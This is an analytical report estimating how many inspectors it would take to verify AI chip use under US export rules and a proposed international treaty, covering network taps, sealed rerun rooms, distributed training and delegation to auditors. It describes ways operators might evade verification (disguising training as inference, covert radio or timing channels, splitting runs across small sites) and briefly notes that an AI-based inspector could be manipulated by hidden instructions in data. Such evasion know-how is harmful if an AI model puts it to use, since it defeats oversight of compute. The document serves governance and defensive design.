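Based on the caseload figures given earlier, an average BIS case gets about 38 days of an agent's time. That is about the same as a year of quarterly visits to one chip factory under the low estimate, and a case the size of Super Micro must take many times more. BIS also needs agents for work that doesn't involve chips. Its investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal 2025, including some over firearms for Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela and a machine tool for Russia. It also detained 705 shipments and seized 232 that year.

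The agency could reduce this work by starting with the three main distributors. Auditing each one monthly, at 10 person-days per audit, would take fewer than four people. Their sales records would show which resellers buy the most AI chips, and auditors could visit those first.

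## How many people would it take to verify what a data centre's chips are doing?

A technician with a list of serial numbers could learn within days to count the chips in a data centre. Finding out what the chips have been computing requires specialists, because a server looks much the same whatever it is running. Scher and Thiergart point out that training a new model and answering customers' questions with a finished one (called inference) both consist of basic arithmetic. They also think a state could tolerate training 20 percent more slowly to make its training look like inference.

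Baker and colleagues are concerned with uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, so a method that misses a small share of a site's computing may still be good enough.

### From a log to a repeat run

Most verification designs start with a log of everything the chips do. For a training run, the operator also keeps the data, the settings and saved copies of the model, so someone else can repeat any part of the run. But an operator who is breaking the rules can leave a job out of the log or describe it falsely, so inspectors need evidence from another source.

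Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a way to get it when neither side trusts the other's people or chips:

1. Network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic on a cable, sit on every link between a group of AI servers and the outside world.
2. Each tap converts the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data and that nobody can turn back into the data. It signs the hashes and sends them to the inspecting side. The operator keeps the traffic itself, and a list of which hashes belong to which jobs.
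3. The inspecting side picks some hashes at random, perhaps months later, and demands the data behind them.
4. The operator feeds the data into a sealed room inside the data centre. It contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each set checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and tests whether the rules allow it.
5. If the computers agree, a very short result leaves the room.

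An operator fails the check if they can't produce the data or if the data don't match the hash. If the repeat run gives a different answer, or the computers' results differ from each other, the log may be false or something may have broken, and someone has to investigate.

Repeating a job exactly in the room requires knowing the type of chip, the model, the software versions, how the operator divided the job between chips, and how many requests the chips were handling together. Only the last changes from moment to moment during inference, so recording all five should add little overhead.

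The number of jobs inspectors need to rerun doesn't grow with the size of the site. By the usual sampling arithmetic, if they rerun 3,000 randomly chosen jobs and find no problems, they can be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.1 percent of all jobs were false or forbidden.

The taps record only the traffic on the cables they are attached to. A dishonest operator might send results out by radio or through the power lines, so the design also needs filters, jammers and sensors. Cankaya doesn't expect these to stop every leak, but thinks they could keep hidden traffic below a few kilobits per second.

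Baker and colleagues describe a form of compute accounting in which inspectors estimate the chips' total computing from measurements such as power use. This method is less precise than the taps, and it still requires a secure place to rerun some of the jobs.

### Who builds and runs each part

The table combines the two papers. Parts of it are a best guess because the papers leave some of the assignments open, including how to install the taps securely.

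| Part | Who builds it | Who installs and runs it | Who audits it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log of jobs | Operator's engineers | Operator | Inspecting side, through repeat runs |
| Network taps | Inspecting side, ideally with several suppliers | Technicians from both sides install them, then they run unattended | Operator recalculates the hashes, and both sides take a random sample apart |
| Fibre splitters and one-way links | Ordinary suppliers | Technicians from both sides | Both sides, if necessary under a microscope |
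| Sealed room | Each party supplies its own computers | Both sides guard it | The computers check each other's results |
| Software that judges the jobs | Machine learning and security engineers | Runs automatically | Testers who try to fool it |

Technicians and guards can do most of the verification work. Machine learning engineers, who are scarce, write and test the software, and a single team can do that for all sites.

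Installation could take a lot of people at the start. Baker and colleagues say that precise results might require a sensor or tap for every chip, while one per server rack would do if larger errors are acceptable. Suppose there are 100 data centres with 10,000 chips each, in racks of 72. At one person-day per rack, fitting them all would take about 63 people a year. One device per chip, at half an hour each, would take 284. (These figures are invented, like all the staffing calculations in this section.)

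### What people can do before the tools are ready

Scher and Thiergart stress that giving inspectors access can often make up for missing technology. In the simplest example, inspectors read the code that the chips are running. This requires no new devices, but it exposes the developer's most valuable secrets.

One suggested compromise is for inspectors to read the code once while measuring the chips' power use and network traffic. Afterwards they would watch only the measurements, and ask to see the code again if the readings changed. An operator could also switch some chips off, which inspectors could confirm from the power supply, but any useful work those chips were doing would stop.

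Some judgements are hard even for inspectors with full access. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have inspectors confirm that permitted training runs use only approved methods. A technician could compare file names with a list, but recognising a disguised new training method would take research experience.

Interviews need even less technology. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies listed for three well-known models, and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. If two interviewers spend a day on each person, including preparation and notes, interviewing everyone once a year would take between three and eleven interviewers per developer. That is a small staff, but it's unclear how reliable interviews would be, because a government could restrict a secret project to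 a small group it trusts. Interviews will also become less useful as AI does more of the engineering, since fewer people will know what is going on.

### Three ways to cover 100 data centres

Return to the 100 data centres with 10,000 chips each.

With periodic visits, a team of two technicians and three engineers might spend six days at each site, four times a year. Each visit would take 30 person-days, so covering 100 sites would take 12,000 person-days a year. If each inspector spends 100 days a year in the field, the agency would need 120 inspectors, 72 of them engineers.

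Keeping an inspector on site at all times takes about five people per post, since one person works roughly 1,700 of the year's 8,760 hours after holidays, sickness and training. Two posts at each of 100 sites would take about 1,000 people. If one post at each site is for an engineer, the agency needs about 500 engineers, more than ten times the entire staff of the European Commission's unit for supervising powerful AI models.

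Having engineers on site at night would be wasteful, because they can check the logs and hashes the next day. Covering only office hours takes 1.2 people per site. With a guard around the clock and an engineer during the day, the total falls to about 620 people.

With remote monitoring, staff in a central office watch the cameras and check results, and send a team when something looks wrong. Suppose the office has ten round-the-clock posts, each covering ten sites. Thirty engineers maintain the software, and 12 technicians look after the devices. Each site runs 3,000 checks a day, of which one in 100,000 fails for technical reasons. Each failure requires an engineer and two technicians to visit the site for three days. About 1,100 visits a year would be needed, and these would take 99 people.

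| Arrangement | People | Of whom engineers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four visits a year | 120 | 72 |
| Two permanent posts, one for an engineer | 1,000 | 500 |
| One permanent guard post, engineer in office hours | 620 | 120 |
| Remote monitoring with call-outs | 190 | 63 |

None of these totals includes managers or laboratory staff.

Periodic visits are the cheapest option, but they leave almost three months between inspections, which may be long enough for a forbidden training run. If the taps have kept a record, inspectors can check what happened between visits. Otherwise, they mostly learn what the site runs while they are there.

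The staffing estimate for remote monitoring depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If one check in 10,000 fails instead of one in 100,000, the call-outs alone would require about 990 people. If one in a million fails, they would require about ten. Nobody knows what the real rate would be, because nobody has built the whole system. The agency can't ignore the failures, since a cheat could pass off a real violation as a fault. Cankaya says the two sides would have to test for common errors beforehand and agree on how to investigate the rest.

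Remote monitoring may also need guards. Cankaya assumes that someone or something continuously monitors who enters the data centre, what equipment they touch and whether the cables are still in place. Cameras and sensors might be enough, but if the two sides insist on one guard post at each site, the total rises from 190 to 690 people, more than the option with a guard and a daytime engineer would need. Most of the saving therefore comes from replacing the guards, which better verification software won't necessarily do.

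### How close the tools are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates 20 methods from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rates physical inspection "currently deployable", but inspection takes a lot of labour. Most of the methods that would replace inspectors under a treaty still require research. Scher and Thiergart's estimates, from November 2024, cover some tools in more detail.

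| Tool | Readiness | Possible saving in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cameras and jointly watched entrances | Within two years, according to Scher and Thiergart | Up to 450 of the 500 guards at one post per site |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart), or near-term with some engineering (Ansari) | Visits shrink from 30 to 12 person-days, so 48 inspectors instead of 120 |
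| Identifying jobs from power and network readings | Usable if the operator cooperates (Ansari) | Few people, but helps to choose which sites to visit |
| Taps with repeat runs | Parts are on sale, but repeat runs may take one to five years (Scher and Thiergart) | About 60 of the 120 daytime engineers |
| Chips that measure their own computing | Needs research (Ansari) | Possibly most staff on site, but only in the long run |

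Limiting the connections between chips may be the best option if a treaty comes soon. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow links can carry text answers to customers, but not the updates that chips must exchange in a large training run. A technician can check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code.

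But this may not work for long. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small compared with the leading ones, but if the methods keep improving, the limits would have to become so strict that they interfere with legitimate work. The limits already rule out some video and image services.

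Software that identifies jobs from power and network readings has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Ansari cautions that nobody had systematically tested it against operators who try to evade it. Researchers are now collecting data for such tests. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the current drawn by Nvidia H200 chips, with training hidden inside what was supposed to be routine work for customers.

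Network taps are an established technology. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 tapping devices in Frankfurt to record and timestamp its traffic. An AI treaty would also need equipment that removes hidden messages from the traffic and that neither side can reprogram. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" for capturing the traffic, but leaves it to others to decide whether the computing jobs comply with the rules.

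Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. They let an operator prove that a computation took place as claimed without revealing the data. In Cankaya's example, a company with 200,000 chips sets aside 100 of them to produce proofs. If no proof fails in a day, there is 95 percent confidence that less than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules. These figures are for a model with 13 billion parameters, and one 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips to produce the same number of proofs.

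Chips that measure their own computing are further off. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, plus another four years before enough of them are in use.

AI could also do some of the engineers' work. Researchers have built an inspector from Anthropic's Claude that uses measurements such as power use and temperature to assess whether chips are training a model. The agency in the example might then need fewer than 30 software engineers, but it would need people to test whether an operator can manipulate the AI with instructions hidden in the data.

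### Could inspectors steal the secrets?

An inspector who can read a developer's code could also leak it. Scher and Thiergart think that by the time states want a treaty with such inspections, this information may be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. If states refuse access for this reason, hiring more inspectors won't help.

Cankaya proposes keeping the inspectors away from the data. Only hashes leave the building during normal operation, and the sealed room releases little more than a pass or fail result. The operator receives a copy of everything that goes out.

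The inspecting side's computers might still hide information in the timing of their signals, so the operator's equipment receives each message and resends it at a different time. The original sender gets a copy back so it can confirm that the operator didn't change the message. A computer could also send a single bit of information by failing on purpose, so the two sides agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

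Baker and colleagues propose a similar division for a separate building. The inspecting side would run the computers in an inner room, and the operator's side would control the outer room, block radio signals and check that nobody leaves with a storage device.

When inspectors enter a data centre, the operator's staff can accompany them, as in nuclear inspections. The 120 inspectors in the first arrangement spend 12,000 days a year on site, so operators would need to employ about 27 escorts to provide one for every two inspectors. Cankaya also suggests mixed teams whose members watch each other.

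These measures make theft harder, but the sealed room remains a weak point because the inspecting side's computers work directly on secret data there. Cankaya warns that even a few bits leaked from it could matter. Guarding a room in each of 100 data centres would take 500 people, with one guard post per room. Five shared rooms would take only 25, but the data would have to leave the building, at least in encrypted form, and operators would probably prefer the extra guards.

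### What the November 2026 rule asks of BIS

The US rule on remote access is much less demanding than these treaty designs, because it mostly concerns who uses the chips and how much.

A foreign data centre is expected to check whether anyone in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. Its chip suppliers must ask about these checks and keep records of them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead, according to National Law Review.

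Ignorance isn't much of a defence, because "knowledge" under the rule includes being aware of a high probability. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also covers computing used to train models for these customers. Data centres that already serve them above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

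Companies make the first check on their customers, and BIS has to find out whether they did it properly. Suppose 500 foreign data centres have 50 business customers each, 25,000 in all. Spending an hour on each customer would take 14 people a full year. If one in 20 customers has owners who are hard to trace and takes three days to check, that would add 17 people. Spending five days reviewing each site's usage records would add 11, and visiting 100 of the sites, at 12 person-days each, would add 12.

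Reviewing every data centre would take about 55 people, almost as many as the 57 analysts in BIS's 2027 budget request, who are supposed to cover everything the bureau controls. Reviewing one in ten would take only five or six people, but most operators could then expect to go years without hearing from BIS.

Ownership records won't always show whether data centres should be counted together. A Chinese company could rent the equivalent of 500 H100s from each of three data centres, staying below the limit of about 750 at each one. The rule counts the sites together if they share the work, but BIS would need network or job records to prove that they do, and someone who can read them.

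The exemption for recommender systems has the same problem. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes that companies must report to BIS when they use the exemption, so the bureau will at least know which companies to check. But it would still need engineers to check that the chips are really running recommender systems.

The rule also adds work for licensing staff by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although Morrison Foerster says shipments to qualifying companies with US headquarters are excluded if the exporter reports them.

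The legal position is uncertain too. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules did not cover rented computing, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed the bill. Yet National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS now argues that renting advanced chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. If BIS acts on that view, it will have three years of past contracts to investigate as well. Fifty such cases, at the average of 38 agent-days each, would occupy about nine agents for a year.

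## What happens to the numbers when chips are spread over many small sites?

The lower a rule's threshold for computing power, the more sites inspectors have to inspect. The staffing estimates for workload verification assumed 100 data centres with 10,000 chips each, but one proposed treaty would cover any group of more than 16 chips.

The usual figure of about 20 million AI chips worldwide is in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power, rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses this measure, so a Google TPUv7, which can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, counts as 2.3. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million of them were running, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI essay. The total leaves out unsold stock, and Epoch AI's figure for China leaves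 out smuggled chips.

The 20 million figure is also a year old. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, world capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would now be around 50 million. The calculations below still use 20 million because the research on who owns the chips uses that figure. In these calculations, "chip" means one H100-equivalent.

### From 2,000 sites to over a million

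Twenty million chips can form at most 2,000 groups of 10,000, or 1.25 million groups of 16. The table applies the workload formula to these maximums, again with 100 field days per inspector per year, and uses assumed visit lengths.

| Chips per site | Most sites possible | Person-days per visit | Inspectors for one visit a year | Inspectors for four visits a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
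| 10,000 | 2,000 | 12 | 240 | 960 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 4 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 2 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 16 | 1,250,000 | 1 | 12,500 | 50,000 |

A small site takes less time to inspect than a large one, but much more than 1/600 of the time, because inspectors still have to get in, read the paperwork and find the machines.

Visiting every site probably becomes impossible at some point as sites shrink from 1,000 chips each to 100. An agency with 800 inspectors would be large but conceivable. At 16 chips per site, visiting every site once a year would take about 42 times as many people as BIS has in enforcement. At the pace of BIS's end-use checks in fiscal 2025, one round of visits would take about 680 years.

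The real numbers are lower, because a few companies own most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they keep theirs in large data centres, the other 5.8 million chips could form at most about 360,000 groups of 16, which would take 3,600 inspectors to visit once a year. If only 2 million chips were in such groups, there would be 125,000 sites, which would take 1,250 inspectors.

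The maximum is less misleading for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. Visiting all of them four times a year would take 160 to 640 inspectors. The estimate probably misses some company-owned and Chinese data centres, but many of those it includes may have few AI chips.

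### Why the draft treaty stops at 16

The limit of 16 comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly anyone would break the rule by accident. The draft treaty requires approval for training runs above 10^22 operations and bans those above 10^24. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed would pass the first threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the second.

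This reasoning works for one site on its own. If many small sites can train a model together, each could stay under the limit while the group did a forbidden run. (Traders have long split shipments to stay below customs thresholds, as a later section describes.)

### Training a model on linked sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from volunteers who pool computers over the internet. Companies link data centres mostly to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects developers to build larger single sites first. Such a run wouldn't trouble inspectors much, since all of its sites would be huge.

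A government that broke a treaty might spread its chips over small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of sites with 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips.

Slow connections used to rule out training across much smaller sites. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way, over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second, would take about 5,000 years. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites exchange and combine compressed summaries of what changed.

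*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published run of this kind as of March 2026, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave, and at least 70 participants contributed over the course of the run. The table compares the model with INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
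| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Most groups contributing at once | 14, with eight H100s each | 20, with at least eight B200s each |
| Computing between exchanges | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time per exchange | 8.3 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Share of time spent computing | 82 percent | 94.5 percent |

Covenant-72B scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres in 2023. The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each word fragment of training text. That is about half the level at which the draft treaty bans training and 48 times the level at which it requires approval. The smallest groups of chips had eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, which put them just above the treaty's limit of 16 H100 equivalents.

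The 5.5 percent waiting time is only part of the efficiency lost in distributed training. The copies of the model also diverge between exchanges, so the same compute achieves less. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre for the same result.

The penalty also depends on how the sites divide the work. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) tested a method that splits long texts between sites. Over a 300-megabit connection, the method ran more than 20 times slower than on a data centre network, though compression recovered much of the speed. With faster links the loss can be small. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that matched one trained in a single data centre,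 even though it was trained across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

In December 2025, the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models. Their compute had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold for the leading models. At those rates, they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen so soon, because volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips.

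That is reassuring for a rule that covers only the very largest models, but the draft treaty's ban starts at much smaller ones. A group of 16 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 operations alone. A hundred such groups working together could do it in about two weeks, even at half their normal speed.

*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from MIRI, the institute that wrote the draft treaty, addresses this problem by adding a second limit, under which a group of chips also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s. MIRI's simulations suggest that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model and require five times as many sites. The agency would have to register more groups, but a forbidden network would be much bigger and easier to notice.

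### What satellites and sales records can find

Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026) conclude that as the size limit falls, finding undeclared chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. Monitoring known chips holds up better, because inspectors can check each one and, as a last resort, have the whole site's power cut. Tracking new chips also holds up, because few factories make them. Both still get more expensive as the limit falls, because the rule then covers more owners.

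The difficulty with small sites is that they look like ordinary buildings:

| Chips | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Air conditioning like that on 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

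In one test, software that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to establish the exact size limit, and intelligence agencies may do better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on larger sites, of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may lack clear visual signs. Concealment makes sites of any size harder to detect.

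Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so one set covering all of Malaysia might cost as little as $5 million. Sending people to find out which suspicious-looking buildings are data centres is the expensive part.

Sales records are more useful for small sites, but they have gaps too. Researchers haven't traced roughly 4.5 million chips to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute about 1.1 million of these to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. They think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100 sites of 10,000 chips or 62,500 sites of 16. Epoch AI says a developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at once.

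Even a known owner may have chips in many places. Researchers have matched only 15 percent of the total to particular data centres, though they looked only for large ones. The figure for China is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on how much its AI industry seems to need. It also cites a colleague's separate estimate of about 2.7 million, which includes smuggled chips and capacity, some of it presumably abroad, that Chinese companies rent from Western providers.

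### Moving the chips

The draft treaty would deal with small sites mainly by eliminating them. Data centres with more than 10,000 chips would mostly stay where they are, under monitoring. Owners of groups of fewer than 1,000 chips, but above the limit, would have to move the chips into monitored buildings and could still use them remotely.

Suppose 2 million chips are in 125,000 groups just above the limit, and it takes two person-days to supervise each move. That is 250,000 person-days, or 2,500 inspectors for a year. Afterwards the chips would fill 200 sites of 10,000, and 96 inspectors could visit each of those four times a year. Leaving the chips where they are would take 1,250 inspectors every year for one visit per site. Moving them therefore saves labour after a little over two years, and the inspections are more frequent. (These figures, like those for the other responses, are illustrations.)

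The timetable is harder to believe. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to move everything, which would take about 7,600 inspectors in this example. In an appendix to the same document, the coalition is expected to find sites with more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those with more than 1,000 by day 10, but not to finish registering the smallest ones until the second year. Spreading the moves over two years would require only 1,250 inspectors. The agency could also supervise only a random tenth of the moves.

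### Registering chips at sale

With a register, the chips stay where they are and sellers record who bought them. If the register had 1.25 million entries and 1 percent of them raised a query that took half a day to resolve, the queries would occupy 28 analysts. A further 30 staff, working as inspectors, could make 3,000 random visits a year. If they found no false entries, the agency could be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.1 percent of all entries were false.

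Fifty-eight people is very few for that many sites. But inspectors would check only registered chips, and chips sold before the register began may never be added to it. Under the draft treaty, countries need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of small numbers of chips, on the assumption that few of them will be unaccounted for once the larger groups are registered. That seems optimistic, since about a million chips may have no known owner today.

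### Raising the limit

If inspectors visit only sites with at least 1,000 chips, there could be at most 20,000 such sites, and 800 inspectors could inspect each one once a year. However, an unmonitored site just under that limit could perform 10^24 operations in about 12 days, so the limit on chips can't rise much unless the limit on training rises too.

Some other proposals set both thresholds higher. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would ban training above 10^27 operations and regulate computing systems with about the speed of 1,000 H100s or more. A site with the speed of 1,000 H100s would take over 30 years to perform 10^27 operations.

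Better training methods would gradually undo this. The draft treaty cites a historical trend of the compute needed for a given level of ability falling by two-thirds each year, and Barnett cites estimates of even faster progress. At the slower rate, a limit of 1,000 chips would have to fall to about 12 within four years to give the same protection. The draft treaty would restrict AI research partly for this reason, which would give inspectors another job.

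### Following leads instead of visiting sites

For the smallest sites, an agency could rely on analysts, informants and investigators. This mostly fits the draft treaty, which rates satellites and electricity records as useful mainly for large sites, and undercover operations and black-market monitoring as more useful for small ones. It rates whistleblowers as equally useful at every size down to 16 chips. Barnett also suggests asking internet providers to look for traffic that might come from distributed training.

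Suppose the agency receives 10,000 leads a year and an analyst spends half a day on each. One in ten leads becomes a case, and each case takes 38 agent-days, the BIS average. Of these cases, 200 end in an inspection that takes six person-days. The agency would need 23 analysts, 173 investigators and 12 inspectors. This total of 208 depends on the number of leads, so it would be the same for 10,000 sites or a million.

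When chips are spread over many small sites, an agency may only need to catch networks large enough to matter, and many people could report those. MIRI expects a secret training run on the scale of the leading models to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. Ansari reports a sceptic's argument that regulating AI computing in general would require total control of distributed computing, which the sceptic calls unrealistic at best. That argument is persuasive if the agency's aim is to know what every small site is doing.

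If each site had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being reported, independently of the others, a network of 10,000 sites would almost certainly have at least one reported within a year. A network of 100 would have only about a 10 percent chance, and a hundred groups of 16 chips would be enough to break the draft treaty's ban. After one site was reported, investigators would still have to trace the others.

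## Which tasks can be handed to others, and what does supervising them cost?

An agency that can't hire enough inspectors can hand some of their work to others. Chip sellers already screen their customers, operators can count their own chips, and software can read logs. But delegates make mistakes and some have reasons to lie, so supervising them takes up part of the time the agency saves.

A task's delegability mostly depends on four things:

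- whether the work is cheaper to check than to do. An inspector can test a count of 100,000 chips with a sample of about 300, but the only way to check an interview is usually to hold another one;
- how much harm an unnoticed error would cause;
- whether the delegate gains from a false report. A reseller makes money on a shipment even if the buyer is a front company;
- whether the task needs legal powers or secret information, such as the right to search a building or the intelligence reports that help BIS choose its targets.

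The table rates eight tasks by these tests. The ratings are judgements.

| Task | Cheaper to check than to do? | Harm from an unnoticed error | Who gains from a false report? | Legal powers or secrets needed? | Best done by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting chips | Yes, by recounting a sample | High if many are missing | Operator, seller | Only access to the site | Auditors or machines, with back-checks |
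| Customer checks | Partly, since a hidden owner is as hard to find the second time | High | Seller, cloud company | Sometimes intelligence on front companies | Sellers first, the agency for risky customers |
| Targeting | No, because nobody sees the targets it missed | High | Anyone who might be a target | Intelligence | The agency, with software |
| Log analysis | Yes, by repeating a sample | Moderate if other checks follow | Operator | Access to trade secrets | Software |
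| Re-running workloads | Yes, by comparing several machines' results | High | Operator | Access to trade secrets | Machines that both sides trust |
| Interviews | No | Moderate | Employer | Sometimes the power to compel answers | The agency |
| Surprise inspections | Partly, by a second visit | High | Operator, or an auditor who wants repeat business | Right of entry | The agency or a partner government |
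| Judging violations | No, because a reviewer has to reread the file | High, also for the accused | The accused company | Both | The agency |

Counting and log analysis involve a lot of routine work and are among the easiest tasks to delegate. Choosing what to inspect and judging violations mostly stay with the agency and need its most experienced people. Delegation will therefore reduce the number of junior inspectors more than the number of experts.

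### When delegating saves work

A simple rule combines most of these tests. Delegate a task if

**k + q·c + (1 − q)·f·L < c**

where c is what it costs the agency to do the task itself, k is the cost of handling the delegate's report, q is the share of reports that the agency back-checks, f is the share that are false, and L is the loss from a false report that nobody notices. The rule is only an illustration, as are the numbers below.

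Suppose an inspection would take the agency 10 person-days, and handling an outsider's report takes one. The agency repeats a tenth of the inspections and would spend up to 200 person-days to prevent one unnoticed false report. If 2 percent of the reports are false, delegating an inspection takes the equivalent of 5.6 person-days: 1 for handling the report, 1 for repeat inspections, and 3.6 for the expected loss from unnoticed false reports. That is a little over half of what the agency would spend doing the work in-house. If 6 percent are false, the total rises to 12.8 person-days, and the agency should send its own people. The two options break even when about 4.4 percent of reports are false.

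The back-checks take more time than they save by catching errors. At a false-report rate of 2 percent, each one takes 10 person-days and prevents an average loss of four. They are worthwhile if expecting them makes delegates report more honestly. If dropping the back-checks raised the false-report rate from 2 to 6 percent, the total time spent and lost would rise from 5.6 to 13 person-days.

The rule makes in-house work look better than it is because it assumes that the agency's own inspectors never miss anything. If they overlooked a problem in 1 percent of inspections, in-house work should be counted as 12 person-days instead of 10. The rule also requires a number for L, and nobody has a good way of converting damage to national security into person-days.

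### How Gujarat made its auditors more honest

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, the economists who studied extra inspections in Gujarat, also tested private auditors there and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Under the state's usual system, each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution for the regulator. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59 percent actually did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

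In the two-year experiment, researchers changed the auditing rules for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants responded by polluting less.

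An 80 percent reduction would lower a false-report rate of 30 percent (an invented figure) to 6 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, delegation at 30 percent makes sense only if an unnoticed false report does harm equivalent to less than about 30 person-days of work, or three times the work of an inspection. At 6 percent, the limit rises to about 148 person-days. An agency could therefore reasonably use reformed auditors for much more serious matters, but perhaps still not for the most serious ones.

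The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. An AI inspectorate that copied only the back-checks and let data centres keep choosing their auditors might get a much smaller improvement.

### One government employee for every 33 Boeing delegates

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft designs on its behalf. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, reported that an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 of these delegates. Even if they had done nothing else, those 45 people could have repeated only about 3 percent of the delegates' work. But Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told the Senate that year that ending delegation would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

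Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had made part of the flight control software more powerful during development, and the Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers didn't know about the change. More back-checks might not have helped, because repeating the safety analysis of an outdated design would give the same reassuring result. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that a House committee later published, 39 percent of the delegates who answered also perceived undue pressure.

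Boeing had strong reasons to avoid this outcome, since the crashes cost it more than $20 billion. A chip seller has less to lose if a customer secretly sends servers on to China, because the seller has already been paid and may never hear about the diversion.

After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA took back the final inspection of each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume these inspections in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors doing the rest. This supervision is expensive, but it lets the FAA compare its results with Boeing's. An AI inspectorate could start the same way with a new auditor and do fewer of the inspections itself as the auditor's record improves.

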